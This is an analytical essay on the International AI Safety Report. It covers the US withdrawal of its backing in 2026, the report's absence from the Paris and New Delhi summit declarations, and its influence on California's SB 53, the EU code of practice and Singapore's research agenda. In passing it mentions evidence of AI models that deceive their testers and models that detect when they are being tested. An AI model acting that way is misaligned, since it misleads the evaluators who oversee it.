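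The second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, still counted 30 countries as backers. If that figure was up to date, the United States dropped out in the ten weeks before the 2026 report appeared.

The change hardly showed in the publicity. The usual phrase, "over 30 countries and international organisations", is still accurate for the 2026 report because the total, which includes three organisations, fell only from 33 to 32. PR Newswire carried the phrase in November, when the team still counted 30 countries, so it was not invented to hide the American absence. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report used almost the same words in its release of 3 February, which does not mention the United States.

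### What is known about the American decision

Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public reason and did not answer a request for comment. According to TIME's newsletter *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*, which summarised Harry Booth's reporting on the decision, the Trump administration "declined to sign off" on a report that 30 governments and international organisations had "cosigned".

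The United States declined to be named in the Report. Describing this as a refusal to sign makes it sound more like rejecting a treaty than it was, because no government signs the Report.

No American official appears to have explained the decision since. The closest statements are about international AI policy in general. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered later in February, the head of the White House science office said the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees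 value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He added that the administration had not decided how to proceed. Neither man is reported to have mentioned the Report.

### Was it the content, or a wider withdrawal?

One possible explanation is that the United States was leaving international bodies of many kinds. On 7 January 2026, less than four weeks before the Report came out, Trump ordered the government to stop participating in and funding 66 organisations, 31 of them UN entities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) justifies this by saying that the organisations operated against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) notes that they included the IPCC,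 so the administration was willing to leave the body that had inspired the Report.

The timing fits well, but the order does not fully explain the decision. The order concerned international organisations, and the Report is a publication with a British secretariat, so there was no membership to end. The United States also did not reject every international text on AI. That same month, it endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, along with China, the EU and every other member of the G7, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

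The other explanation is that the administration disliked the report's content, or its whole subject. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, had already told partner scientists in March 2025 to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also advised governments not to join "purely symbolic" international efforts.

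Some changes in the 2026 report should have suited the administration. Kratsios gave climate and equity as examples of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and the report no longer had chapters on bias or the environment. The United States had backed the 2025 edition, which included them, but that edition was finished under Joe Biden. The 2026 report still covered loss of control, which Kratsios might well call speculative, but it also covered cyberattacks, on which the administration later acted. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models, so that officials could check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. The Commerce Department also restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before lifting the restrictions at the end of that month (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos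 sends mixed signals*, 2026). These decisions came months after the report, so they are only indirect evidence of what officials thought in January, but they make it hard to believe that the administration rejected the idea of dangerous AI altogether.

The comments on earlier drafts don't explain the refusal to be named either. Officials may have asked for changes and been dissatisfied with the result, or specialists at the Commerce Department may have reviewed the drafts as usual before someone more senior decided against further involvement. Officials who objected only to particular findings could have chosen a milder option, a published dissent like Seoighe's. Refusing to be named at all suggests a broader objection, either to the whole report or to international projects of this kind.

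The US administration's distrust of international bodies and its dislike of talk about AI safety may both have played a part in its decision to stay out of the report. The American comments on the drafts would help to show how much the content mattered, but neither the secretariat nor the US government has published them.

### What the other governments do when they back the report

Backing the report takes very little effort, since a government only has to find one person to read drafts and attend some meetings. Governments have chosen very different people. The EU's nominee, Juha Heikkilä, advises the European AI Office, and Singapore's, Denise Wong, is a senior official at its media and technology regulator. China and India both chose professors, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. All four stayed, which is good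 evidence that their governments still see some value in the project, though it shows little about their views on any particular risk.

Some governments also publicise the results. The Australian government has a page that summarises the 2026 report and names Australia's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and the Australian groups that contributed. The report makes no recommendations, but the government concludes that the uncertainty about AI's future shows a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices.

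The Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily covered the report favourably and highlighted its passages on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Governments that take part can use such passages to show that outside experts have noticed their policies, which gives them a reason to stay whether or not they accept the findings.

The UK has by far the largest commitment, since it pays for the work, publishes the results and supplies most of the secretariat. Its support has continued through a change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government commissioned the Report and set up a panel, announced in February 2024, that included both the United States and China. Labour ministers have presented both full editions. American support did not last through the first full edition produced after Trump replaced Biden.

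### What the ministers wrote about safety

In 2025, the UK and France, the host of the next summit, wrote a joint foreword to the report. Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK put safety at the centre of it. They wanted a better understanding of "how AI can be developed safely" and spoke of mastering the risks together. They also gave an economic argument: "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety: safety brings trust!"

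A year later, in his foreword to the 2026 report, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, still linked trust to adoption but did not say that safety produces trust. He used the word "safety" only in the report's title and his own job title, and never used "risk". He asked for a shared understanding of AI "capabilities" and looked forward to "security, opportunity and growth". The UK had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

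The UK continued to fund the report and to express concern for safety. In the press release issued with the report, Narayan said the government was "determined to keep people safe as this technology develops". But ministers now present the project more as a support for growth than as a warning.

The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote much more directly about safety. He called safety and security "critical priorities", and said that existing ways of managing risks were immature and lacked good measurements. He named specific methods, including model tests, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises to take certain precautions if its model reaches a certain level of capability. He connected safety in India and other developing countries with inclusion and with institutions that are ready to deal with AI.

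That is a little surprising, because developing countries are often assumed to care mainly about access to AI. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that attention to safety holds such countries back. Vaishnaw, a minister in the host government, had just signed a foreword that treats safety and access as parts of the same job. But he seems to have wanted a broader report, because he described it as covering "concentration of power", although the 2026 edition had dropped its chapter on market concentration.

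### What the Report loses without the United States

The US decision took little expertise from the report, because the Commerce Department lawyer it lost was never a major source of scientific knowledge compared with the contributors at American institutions. Nine of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 report list an American university, among them Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2025, 12 of 30 did, counting the lead writer and the scientific lead. Governments do not choose the writers, so the US decision did not cause this drop. Eight of the 24 Senior Advisers also work at American universities or at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

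Anthropic, Microsoft and other American companies reviewed drafts again in 2026, and OpenAI joined them. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are not on the 2026 list of reviewers, but they were not on the 2025 list either, when the United States was still on the panel. China's government, by contrast, kept its nominee, but the Chinese developer Zhipu did not review the second edition.

The more serious loss is political. TIME judged that the absence of the leading country in AI had called the Report's mission into question. That goes too far if the mission is to collect and assess the evidence, which the writers did much as before, but it is fairer if the mission is to give governments a common starting point. The US government has more direct power than any other over most of the leading developers, and its choices also affect people abroad. By Kratsios's figures, more than three-quarters of the billion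 people using the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. Their governments may now work from an account of the risks that the US government does not recognise.

American officials can also dismiss the Report more easily now that it does not name their government. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards, and people in Washington who share that suspicion might also distrust a report that China still backs and the United States does not. There is no public evidence that this was a reason for the American decision.

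The lack of an American nominee also has a practical drawback, which has probably grown since February. The United States now examines some unreleased models for security risks, and in 2026 it restricted two of them. Its officials may therefore know things about the most advanced systems that published research doesn't cover. A nominee could not have passed on secrets, but could have flagged outdated passages or pointed to evidence that the government was willing to release. American companies can do some of this when they review a draft, though they have a commercial interest in how the Report describes their models.

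## What did the Paris and New Delhi summits do with the report?

Neither summit's final statement mentions the Report, although France and India each contributed a ministerial foreword to the edition published before their summit, and Bengio presented the 2026 report in New Delhi. The statements, which governments agreed on in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi a year later, are mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The Paris statement uses the word "safety" several times, but the word doesn't appear in the New Delhi statement.

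### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, followed by the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the AI Action Summit (2025) and the AI Impact Summit (2026). The Bletchley Park summit was small and by invitation only, and Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* describes Seoul as similarly focused. AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

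France, which co-chaired the Paris summit with India, had broader aims. According to the IEEE Computer Society, the organisers wanted to give many kinds of users access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to make AI environmentally sustainable, and to set up an inclusive framework for governing it. The week's programme included two science days, a cultural weekend and a leaders' meeting.

India wanted to turn the discussion towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Indian government emphasised practical uses in healthcare, energy and education. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to offer other countries an alternative to the United States and China as a technology partner. The summit had also grown. Fathom counted more than 250,000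 registered attendees and 400 official sessions in New Delhi, and other estimates of attendance run as high as 600,000.

Each host could easily change the summit's focus because the series has no permanent secretariat or fixed agenda. Bengio's team can have an edition ready for a summit, but the host decides what the summit covers.

### Paris: a statement without the report

The UK government published the 2025 report 12 days before the leaders met in Paris, when diplomats had probably done most of their drafting. Transformer's *Leaked* revealed a version of the summit statement dated 30 January, one day after the report came out. That version barely mentioned AI risks, and experts called it a "wasted opportunity". The late publication only partly excuses this, since the nominees of 30 governments, including France's, had already seen drafts of the report.

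The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has one paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it, the participants praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only use of the word "risk" in the statement. Elsewhere they reaffirmed their commitment to start a scientific panel at the UN, but they did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which many of them had just backed.

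The Paris summit's statement touches on five of the six systemic risks that have chapters in the 2025 report: jobs, the divide between rich and poor countries, market concentration, the environment and intellectual property. It does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The 2026 report dropped four of those five systemic risks and kept all three risks that the statement omits. The report was returning its focus to frontier AI while the summits turned to AI's wider effects on society.

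China signed in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 signatory countries. The French presidency's first list has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice. Of the 30 countries that backed the 2025 report, 24 are on that list.

The American refusal was expected, as Transformer had already reported that US officials were unlikely to sign. Vice President J.D. Vance complained in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety", but the statement contained so little about safety that that concern can hardly be the whole reason. The participants had also endorsed gender equality, sustainable development and new UN bodies, and the Trump administration was hostile to much of that agenda. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which includes none of these. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both in the title of the Paris statement,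 do not appear in the declaration.

The UK government gave a different explanation, saying that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. If that was the real reason, the British complaint was closer to Bengio's than to Vance's. Bengio said afterwards that the summit had missed an opportunity to take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

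*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations. That is a fair description of the statement's thanks, but the signatories added almost nothing on the dangers discussed at the earlier summits.

### Two institutions drop the word "safety"

Three days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models and host the Report's secretariat, so the new name had no obvious practical effect on the Report. The next edition left out the chapter on bias, but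 nobody has shown that the changes at the institute led to this.

The second renaming came in December 2025, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government testing bodies had formed the network in November 2024. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* after a meeting in San Diego, and said the new name reflected the network's priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

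The network still consisted of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Its members had been comparing methods of testing AI before the change and planned to do more. Measurement is a narrower job than safety, because two governments can agree on how to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack and still disagree about whether anyone should release it.

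The United States stayed in the renamed network. The new name may have made that easier, because the country had already turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. About two months later, it declined to be named in a report that still had "safety" in its title. The title can't have been the only reason, because the same administration had earlier kept a nominee on the panel.

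### New Delhi: an hour in the programme

The Report had a clearer place at the Indian summit, at least in the programme. India's technology ministry had approved a preparatory event in November 2025 called "Science, Safety and Society", which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised with two Indian think tanks. The Chair's office announced on 3 February that the findings of the 2026 report would "inform discussions" at the summit. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties, but that countries could also coordinate informally and that meetings like this one helped.

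Bengio presented the report at a one-hour session on the morning of 20 February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) includes a transcript. When the moderator asked what had changed most since 2025, he chose AI agents. A chatbot user reads each answer and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. He added that agents had begun to interact with one another, that researchers had not studied this enough, and that the early signs were "a bit concerning".

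Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that countries that want to use AI widely have to take an interest in its safety even if they don't develop it. She compared this to aviation, since Singapore does not make aircraft but could not run a busy airport without attending to how others build and maintain them. She also warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens a "false promise" of protection. As an example of a well-targeted rule, she described a 2025 Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images after someone reports them.

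Teo was the only minister on the panel, and the Report is written for readers like her. The other speakers were Bengio; Adam Beaumont, who directs the institute that hosts the secretariat; and Alondra Nelson, one of the Report's Senior Advisers. The moderator, Lee Tiedrich, was another Senior Adviser, so for much of the session people connected with the Report were explaining it to an audience. The session received some press coverage. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, led with the warning that governments may be unprepared for AI that acts on its own.

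### What the governments agreed in New Delhi

Diplomats had settled the declaration's wording on security before Bengio spoke. The final wording was already in a draft that circulated in Brussels on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). That draft was a revision, so an earlier version may have contained more, but nobody weakened the passage at the summit itself. The 2026 report had been public for one week when the draft circulated.

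The full text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven thematic sections, on subjects such as skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. In the section called "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments described "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for trust and economic benefits. They acknowledged that it was important to understand "the potential security aspects" better, and supported industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policies. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that any country can adapt.

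The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. In his foreword to the 2026 report, however, Ashwini Vaishnaw called safety and security critical priorities. India was evidently willing to be blunt about risk in a scientific publication, but it did not put the same language into a text that scores of governments had to accept.

The declaration had 88 endorsements at first, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit. The ministry's list now has 92 names, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes all 29 countries that backed the 2026 report except Nigeria and Türkiye.

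The United States endorsed the declaration despite its opposition to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, spent most of his speech on a sales pitch, offering other countries "strategic autonomy" through American chips, cloud services and models that they would run under local control. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It may also show only that accepting the text required the United States to give up nothing. China, which had been prominent in Paris, sent a smaller delegation and made fewer announcements, possibly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

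AI companies also made new promises, which were weaker than the ones from Seoul. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they will share anonymised information about how people use AI and improve their tests in different languages and settings. Better multilingual testing would help with the cultural gaps described in the 2026 report. But the companies did not say in New Delhi at what point they would hold back a dangerous model. As the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also points out, the stronger Seoul promises had a limited effect, and several companies that signed them had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

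### The three declarations side by side

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangers named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | "Risks of AI to information integrity" | None |
| Safety | The main subject | One aim among many, with praise for earlier summits | The word is absent; "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" instead |
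| Scientific evidence | A shared understanding of the risks | A planned UN panel | A better understanding of "potential security aspects" |
| Mention of the Report | None; the UK commissioned it the next day | None | None |
| Overlap with the Report's backers | All 28 countries later backed the 2025 report | 24 of the 30 backers of the 2025 report signed | 27 of the 29 backers of the 2026 report endorsed it |

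The last row is the most awkward for the Report. Governments that nominated an adviser to it did not insist on a sentence about it in New Delhi two weeks later, although "welcoming" or "noting" a document is among the easiest things a government can do in a declaration. They did take note of a charter, two playbooks and several voluntary platforms.

### Did the summits give up on safety?

Critics have good evidence that the summits moved away from safety. In November 2026, Stanford University's AI100 project, which reviews the effects of AI on society, concluded that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) summarised the findings for Russian readers from a Japanese press report. The AI100 experts found that attention had shifted from safety to economic gain and that the declarations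 had no legal force. They also criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a race to win. The earlier Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, but the shift towards economic gain is new.

Others think the later summits corrected a fault in the earlier ones. Twenty-eight countries agreed to the Bletchley Park text, and 90 have endorsed the New Delhi text. Many of the countries that joined later worry more about being shut out of AI than about losing control of it. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, credit India with a less Western-centred agenda, but they also report criticism that corporations captured the summit and that civil society groups were physically kept out. Although the summit was open to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them may have had no influence over the result.

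Brookings argues that safety survived in New Delhi as a practical matter of testing and standards. Its staff heard much about evaluation in side sessions, including the familiar problem that models outgrow existing tests. The Report also seems to have given people a common list of dangers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that specialists brought together by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies in July 2026 saw different international forums converging on the same AI risks, partly because of the Report and the UN panel's first assessment.

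The critics mostly judge the official texts, while the defenders mostly judge what happened around them, so the two views disagree less than they seem to. The critics are right about the texts. Safety was originally the subject of the summit series, but it was later reduced to a paragraph, and then to a passage that does not use the word. The defenders are right that people still heard the evidence, but those people had chosen to attend. Governments' own priorities partly explain this. In consultations before the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

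### A proposal for two tracks

Some of the people who produce the Report have proposed a way for the summits to combine broad participation with serious work on advanced AI. Their January 2025 memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, recommended that the summits keep their core focus on governing advanced AI and split into two tracks. In the first, countries with significant AI capabilities and the major companies based in them would discuss advanced AI and make decisions. The second would be open to many more countries and cover a wider range of subjects.

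Velasco, Schuler and colleagues repeated that advice in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a July 2026 update from the Oxford Martin School. They acknowledged that Paris and New Delhi had brought in more countries, but found that informal structures, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat limited the long-term effect on policy. They want a more durable secretariat, coordination between successive hosts, and technical meetings alongside the summits. Otherwise, they fear, a bigger public event will leave less room for sustained work on frontier AI.

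The 14 authors include Bengio, two people who have worked in the Report's secretariat at Mila (Benjamin Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry), and Stephen Casper, one of the Report's writers. These four know from experience how the present arrangement works, but they also have a stake in the answer, because a permanent track on advanced AI would give the Report a regular audience of the governments that matter most to it.

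Countries that gained a voice in Paris and New Delhi could see the proposal's first track as shutting them out of important decisions again. That track would also need the participation of the United States, whose government opposes global governance of AI. A simpler change would be to publish each edition several months before a summit, while diplomats are still drafting. The evidence would be older by the time ministers met, but a Key Update could cover developments since publication.

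### Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for it, seizing the opportunities of AI for everyone's prosperity and encouraging its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the programme. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the following one in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. Swiss officials told a meeting that Japan has also expressed interest in hosting a later summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

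The word "safe" is back, and the choice of a scientist suggests that evidence may count for more than it did in New Delhi. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026), the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits and to avoid duplicating existing work. Switzerland faces some domestic pressure to do more. Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

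The Swiss government has not announced any role for the Report in Geneva. Unless a new edition appears first, the latest one will be more than 16 months old when ministers meet there.

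## Has the report influenced laws, policies or companies?

The Report has influenced policy documents in California and a research agenda in Singapore, but nobody has traced a law or a company's decision to it alone. Bengio's team made a broader claim in 2025, calling the Report "the authoritative reference for governments and organisations developing AI policies worldwide". No study appears to have measured how often officials cite or use the Report, so the best way to check that claim is to read the policy texts.

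Influence can come in three grades:

- Citation: an official document names the Report.
- Adoption: the people who wrote the document took a concept, a classification or a finding from the Report.
- Decision: a government or company did something because of the Report that it would not otherwise have done.

Citations of the Report are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of influence because officials can add a reference after they have made up their minds. Adoption of its language is harder to establish, since many people describe the dangers of AI in similar words. Showing that the Report changed a decision also requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

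### From the Report to a law in California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety rules on developers of the most expensive AI models. Newsom then asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to help the state find a better approach. According to Wiener's office, they were to base it on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The state therefore wanted a survey of the science, and Bengio's team published one, the International AI Safety Report, four months after the veto.

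In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that they "build directly upon" the 2025 report, which they called "a high-quality international effort to forge expert consensus on the state of AI". They adopted its definition of artificial general intelligence, its three classes of risk and its findings on what AI could and could not do. They also adopted its distinction between established harms, such as scams and bias, and dangers for which the evidence was still growing, such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and they quoted its account of the evidence dilemma in full.

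Bommasani and colleagues then used the dilemma to support a recommendation. "The evidence gaps motivate our exploration of evidence-generating mechanisms", they wrote, and gave three examples: public transparency, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A state that cannot tell whether to act or wait can at least require companies to produce better evidence. They took a clear statement of the problem from the Report but most of the remedy from elsewhere, and they cite other work for the idea of evidence-generating policy. The 2025 report had, however, mentioned the related idea of requiring developers to supply evidence of safety before release.

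Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and credited the state's own experts in the announcement (Governor of California, 2025). Under the law, large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

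The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not name the Report. In their opening findings, the legislators credit the California group. They also name "malicious uses and malfunctions" as possible sources of catastrophe, and give as examples "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". Bommasani and colleagues had used almost the same list, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", when they summarised the 2025 report. Wiener's office quoted their version in a bill analysis published by the California Legislature.

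The wording is so similar that the legislators probably drew on the Report indirectly. They kept two of its three classes of risk and dropped systemic risks, along with the effects on jobs that Bommasani and colleagues had included in the same list.

Legislative staff used the Report more openly. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, cites the Report by page number on AI agents, computing power and cyberattacks, and quotes it on the evidence dilemma. But the analysis's summary of the three classes of risk is nearly word for word the one by Bommasani and colleagues, and uses their term "foundation models", although the footnote cites the Report. Some of what looks like direct use of the Report therefore came through the California group.

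Bengio also prepared slides, *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for a hearing of the same committee. The slides introduce him as the Report's Chair and cite the Report for trends in AI capabilities. The legislators mention testimony at hearings as one reason for passing SB 53, but they do not name the witnesses, so it is unclear whether they meant his.

### Would California have passed the law anyway?

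California would probably have passed a similar law without the Report, because most of the main ideas were already in SB 1047. In 2024 the state Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as aimed at AI-enabled weapons and other severe harms. An Assembly committee discussed loss of control that same year, quoting an open letter from employees of AI companies.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
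| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Trained with 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties | Expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon |
| How much AI must add to the danger | The harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model | Excludes information that is already public in a similar form |
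| Main duty | Follow safety protocols, starting before training | Publish a framework and risk assessments, and report incidents |
| Independent audits | From 2028, under proposed amendments | None |

The third row matters because Kapoor, in the 2025 report, and Bommasani and colleagues both favour judging AI by its marginal risk. But the exclusion of public information in SB 53 is weak evidence of the Report's influence, because SB 1047 contained a version of the same test before the first full edition came out.

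The two bills differ most in what they require of developers, and politics explains much of that difference. In July 2025 SB 53 still required independent audits from 2030, which the Assembly committee presented as part of implementing the experts' recommendations. By September legislators had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff said these changes were a response to the bill's opponents. The Report does not address such choices, including how large California's fines should be.

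Several people also worked on both reports. Bommasani has helped write every edition of the Report, and Singer co-wrote the 2026 edition with Bengio and colleagues. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, one of the Report's Senior Advisers, reviewed the California draft. Without the Report, these people would still have known the research and could have written a similar summary of it.

They would have lacked the Report's international authority. Bommasani and colleagues mention the panel nominated by 30 countries when they introduce the Report. The Assembly's staff describe the whole Report as the work of "nearly 100 internationally recognized experts from 30 countries", which confuses the contributors with the panel. Opponents of an earlier bill in the state had dismissed its dangers as speculative, so it helps to be able to cite experts from other countries as well as local professors.

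The Report probably also saved the California group time. The group released its draft on 18 March 2025, less than seven weeks after the 2025 report came out. By June, however, it needed newer evidence on biological weapons and on models that deceive their testers, and it took much of this from the companies' own documents.

The Report contributed to the reasoning behind California's SB 53, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome. This is still the clearest case of the Report influencing a law, even though California had no seat on the Expert Advisory Panel and the US government was not on the list of backers four months after Newsom signed the bill.

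### The EU's code of practice

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code seems a likely place to find the Report's influence, because Bengio chaired its working group on technical ways to reduce risk. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 report, was one of his vice-chairs, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of another group.

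Yet the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) never mentions the Report. It does name other outside sources, including the international network of AI safety institutes and a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft.

The content does overlap. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks:

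- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The 2025 report has chapters on much the same subjects as the list by Samwald and colleagues, but the similarity alone does not show that they drew on the report. They base their list on "international approaches" and on the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, almost six months before the report. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives standards and metrics from AI safety institutes as examples of such approaches, and the report may have been another.

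The code could even have influenced the Report. In July 2025 Samwald and colleagues wrote that some systemic risks "may emerge at the frontier of model capabilities". Seven months later, the 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which it defined in almost the same way. Privitera was helping to plan that edition while he worked on the code. Both teams could also have taken the idea from the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Because the Report and the code share so many authors, it is hard to tell the Report's influence from that of the people who write it.

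The code could give the Report a formal role. When companies list the risks of a new model, they must consider relevant information from initiatives that the EU's AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the Office endorsed the Report, every company that signed the code would have to consider its relevant findings. There is no sign that the Office has endorsed it.

### Singapore's research agenda

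The Report's influence is easier to see in research planning. In April 2025, Singapore brought together researchers, companies and officials to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes itself as "a comprehensive synthesis of research proposals drawn from the International AI Safety Report" and about a dozen other sources.

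Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. The Report identifies what scientists do not know, and the Consensus turns such gaps into research priorities. For example, it calls for tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

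The group also made societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control. The 2026 report, published a few months earlier, ended with a section on the same subject. But the group attributes the change to the growing number of incidents involving AI, so the report may have had little influence on it.

The 2026 consensus also involves many of the same people as the Report. Bengio and Stuart Russell, another of the Report's Senior Advisers, sit on the consensus's steering committee, and two of its three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, have worked on the Report. The consensus is therefore partly a follow-up by the Report's own team. But its more than 100 contributors include staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from several governments, so the agenda has reached well beyond that team.

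The agenda's contributors hope it will inform research funding, but it is not known whether it has. No funder appears to have said that it chose a project because of the agenda, let alone the Report.

### Government publicity and company decisions

Governments have helped spread the Report, for example through the UK's translated summaries and Australia's official web pages. The Australian page on the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues argues for better risk management, which counts as citation and, in a small way, adoption, but it does not announce any new policy. No national AI strategy appears to have a documented link to the Report as clear as the one in California.

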